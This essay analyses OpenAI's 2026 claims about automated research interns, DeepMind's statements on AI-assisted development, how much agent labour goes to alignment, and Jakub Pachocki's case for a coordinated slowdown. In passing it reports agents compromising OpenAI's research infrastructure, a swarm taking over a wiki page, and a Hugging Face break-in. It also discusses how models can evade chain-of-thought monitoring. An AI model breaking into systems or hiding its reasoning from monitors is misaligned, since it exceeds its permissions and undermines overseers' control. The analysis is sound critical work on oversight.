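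On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher, planned for 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also work under human supervision.

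Gear Live (2026) points out how much the definition's qualifiers matter: the tasks are well defined, a person is steering, and the work lasts days rather than months. The definition gives no success rate, so it isn't clear how often an agent has to finish such a task to count as an intern. A system like this fits the first stage of the staged handover, in which people choose the questions and agents do the experiments.

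Gear Live also objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The company's record on disclosure adds to the concern. Days before the announcement, according to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Still, OpenAI's post includes several facts that don't flatter the company, which makes its figures easier to believe.

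### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tracked how its research organisation used coding agents during 2026. The post calls everyone in the organisation a researcher, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most of the organisation's agent use.

| Measure | How OpenAI calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent labour | Total time that agents ran, in eight-hour days, for each day of human work | 3.1 by mid-August, and below 1 before June |
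| Spending | Cost of running each researcher's agents, at the prices outside developers pay | Over $600 a day for the median researcher, over $7,000 at the 90th percentile |
| Experiments | Number for each person who was running experiments | In August, the highest since tracking began in January 2025 |
| Task success | An AI classifier's judgement of whether agents completed tasks, grouped by how long a person would need | Generally rose from January to July |
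| Kind of work | Share of the agents' output devoted to each type of research activity | All types grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal share |

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they get done. A researcher who leaves four agents running around the clock gets 96 agent-hours, or 12 eight-hour workdays, for each day of human work. If a quarter of the staff did this and nobody else used agents, the average would be 3. It would be the same whether the four agents were testing four good ideas or making four attempts at the same bug. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that an hour of an agent's running time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, though the number may sound like three additional researchers for each person.

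Spending has a similar problem, since it rises if researchers switch to a more expensive model or if agents write more text to reach the same answer. The 90th percentile is also nearly 12 times the median, so a typical researcher's day may look quite different from the heaviest users' days.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output, but agents make it easy to try weak ideas as well as good ones. OpenAI also says its compute grew significantly over the same period, which could explain part of the increase. The count reached its August record even though the company was holding back some of its most important training. On 20 July, OpenAI had shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on 7 August it placed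 new restrictions on work with its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra.

Task success is the most informative of the five measures because it records whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. But it covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, and those are probably the more clearly defined ones. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so they may have picked tasks they already expected agents to manage. Even then, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition of an intern also includes longer tasks that would take a person several days.

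OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but they did very little high-level planning.

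This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. But the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes decisions. An agent might recommend dropping one idea for another in only 20 words, then write thousands of lines of code to test the second. Pfau's point about small judgements also applies, because an agent that is only supposed to build or run an experiment still makes choices that affect the result.

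### Whether research is going faster

OpenAI acknowledges that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures suggest. A new idea improves a model only if people can test it at scale, catch the bugs and add it to a main training run, and a failure at any of these steps can delay the rest. The tasks that are hardest to automate also increasingly limit the overall pace, as they would in a staged handover. The company still thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", citing an impression that many of its staff share.

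Some of OpenAI's best evidence is anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels for researchers, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers have no reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere, so agents have probably relieved a real bottleneck. But that bottleneck is narrow, and relieving it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

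Researchers can also look for faster progress in public records. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines seven problems on which people have steadily improved the efficiency of algorithms, such as training small language and image models or compressing text. As of August 2026, none of the seven, including two on which language models had contributed some of the records, showed a clear acceleration like those in mathematics and software vulnerability discovery. But public records leave out any progress the labs keep secret.

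### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, though Kavukcuoglu did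 not claim that the process runs on its own.

Both accounts may be accurate. The October report accompanied the first of the four models, so the lab's use of AI could have increased afterwards. AI could also be a major factor in several steps without significantly speeding up the whole process. But a company has reasons to play down acceleration in a safety report, where it counts as a risk, and to play it up in an interview about its products. For the period it covers, the report deserves more weight because it assesses the whole research process, while coverage of the interview gives no figure for the speed-up.

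Google DeepMind has also begun to let agents make more decisions. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents control part of the lab's compute and choose experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents control or which experiments they run. Kavukcuoglu says full recursive self-improvement is still far away.

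### How much agent labour goes to alignment

OpenAI gives alignment as one of its reasons for automating research, arguing that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The claim is mostly right about skills, at least for measurable problems like the ones Anthropic's agents worked on.

The skills may not carry over equally well to all alignment research. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published on the same day as the measurements, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. This supports Lermen's expectation that automation will help capabilities research more than alignment research. The gap could appear even if both had the same number of agents.

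OpenAI doesn't report what share of its agents' work or its research compute goes to alignment. It classifies the agents' work by phase, not purpose, so code that trains a model to admit mistakes falls into the same category as code that makes training cheaper. The closest it comes is a statement that, between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. That period was unusual because OpenAI had sharply cut such training, and testing a more secure training environment is not the same as alignment research.

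The missing number matters more as agents do more of the work. The table uses a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in alignment, whose agents do 3,100 workdays of labour for each day the staff work. It counts an agent-workday as equal to a person's, which probably exaggerates what agents contribute.

| How the lab divides its agents | Agent-workdays for alignment | Alignment's share of all labour, human and AI |
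|---|---|---|
| In proportion to staff | 155 | 5% |
| Alignment researchers use half the average | 78 | 3% |
| The lab reserves 20% of agent labour for alignment | 620 | 16% |

In all three cases the lab has the same 50 alignment researchers. Outsiders can't tell whether automation is helping alignment catch up or leaving it further behind unless they know how a real lab divides its agents. The alignment team's use of agents could grow every month while its share of the total falls.

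Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation speeds up progress on capabilities more than progress on safety, or whether people can still oversee AI research as it accelerates. They propose metrics to track both.

Any such figure would require some arbitrary decisions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and became essential to building chatbots, so a lab could reasonably count work on it as alignment research or not. But OpenAI could at least report agent use and compute for its Alignment team and for Safety Systems. It already publishes changes in the compute for one class of model to a tenth of a percentage point, so it should be able to give a rough breakdown by team.

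A published share would also make it easier to check OpenAI's promise, which is that it is working to scale alignment alongside capabilities. OpenAI admits that it can't assume alignment will keep up. As with its 20% compute pledge, outsiders can't tell from the published figures how much it is putting into the effort.

### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Pachocki is more worried than the tone of OpenAI's progress report suggests. He strongly expects that AI progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. In his view, "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

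Pachocki begins by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means the AI tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment means it holds to broader principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and the main difficulty is getting it to generalise to situations that training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

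Pachocki describes a weakness in each of the two main ways to train for alignment. Rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. If a developer instead uses text that encourages good values, as Anthropic did with its advice data, later training on very hard goals may teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning until it justifies whatever achieves the goal. This risk makes it more important to know whether the data that Sonnet 5 created for Opus 4.8 would still work after further reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's researchers did not test.

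OpenAI has no satisfactory theory that predicts how a model will generalise, so it depends on monitoring to find out. Its main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company has tried not to train this reasoning directly, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons:

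- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

He hopes OpenAI can fix some of this, partly by combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Meanwhile, weaker monitoring makes research agents harder to trust just as people are giving them longer tasks.

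Pachocki still wants to build the automated researcher. He points out that earlier advances in alignment, including learning from human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, were closely tied to general progress in AI. He wants to direct automated research towards more discoveries like these and use them to build up safety cases for more capable systems. His examples only partly support this plan. Human feedback made chatbots much more useful, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to develop it. Alignment research without such a benefit may get less attention. Reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible, but further progress in general capabilities is now making it less reliable.

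He thinks the best course is to combine this research with a coordinated slowdown. He argues that the safety standards companies now set for themselves should become widely required conditions for further development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. The strongest argument he sees for moving quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, but he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

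Because Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, his statement gives critics and regulators grounds to demand that the company slow down. But "much longer" could mean months or years, and he doesn't specify what evidence of alignment would be sufficient. OpenAI has a target date for the automated researcher but no comparable public test of whether alignment is ready for it. Pachocki also says the company is focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A coordinated slowdown would have to overcome this competitive pressure.

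In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of this compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should also consider where restricted compute goes. A lab that slows work on its most dangerous model could give the freed compute to its alignment researchers, but it would have to do so deliberately, because other teams will readily use it.
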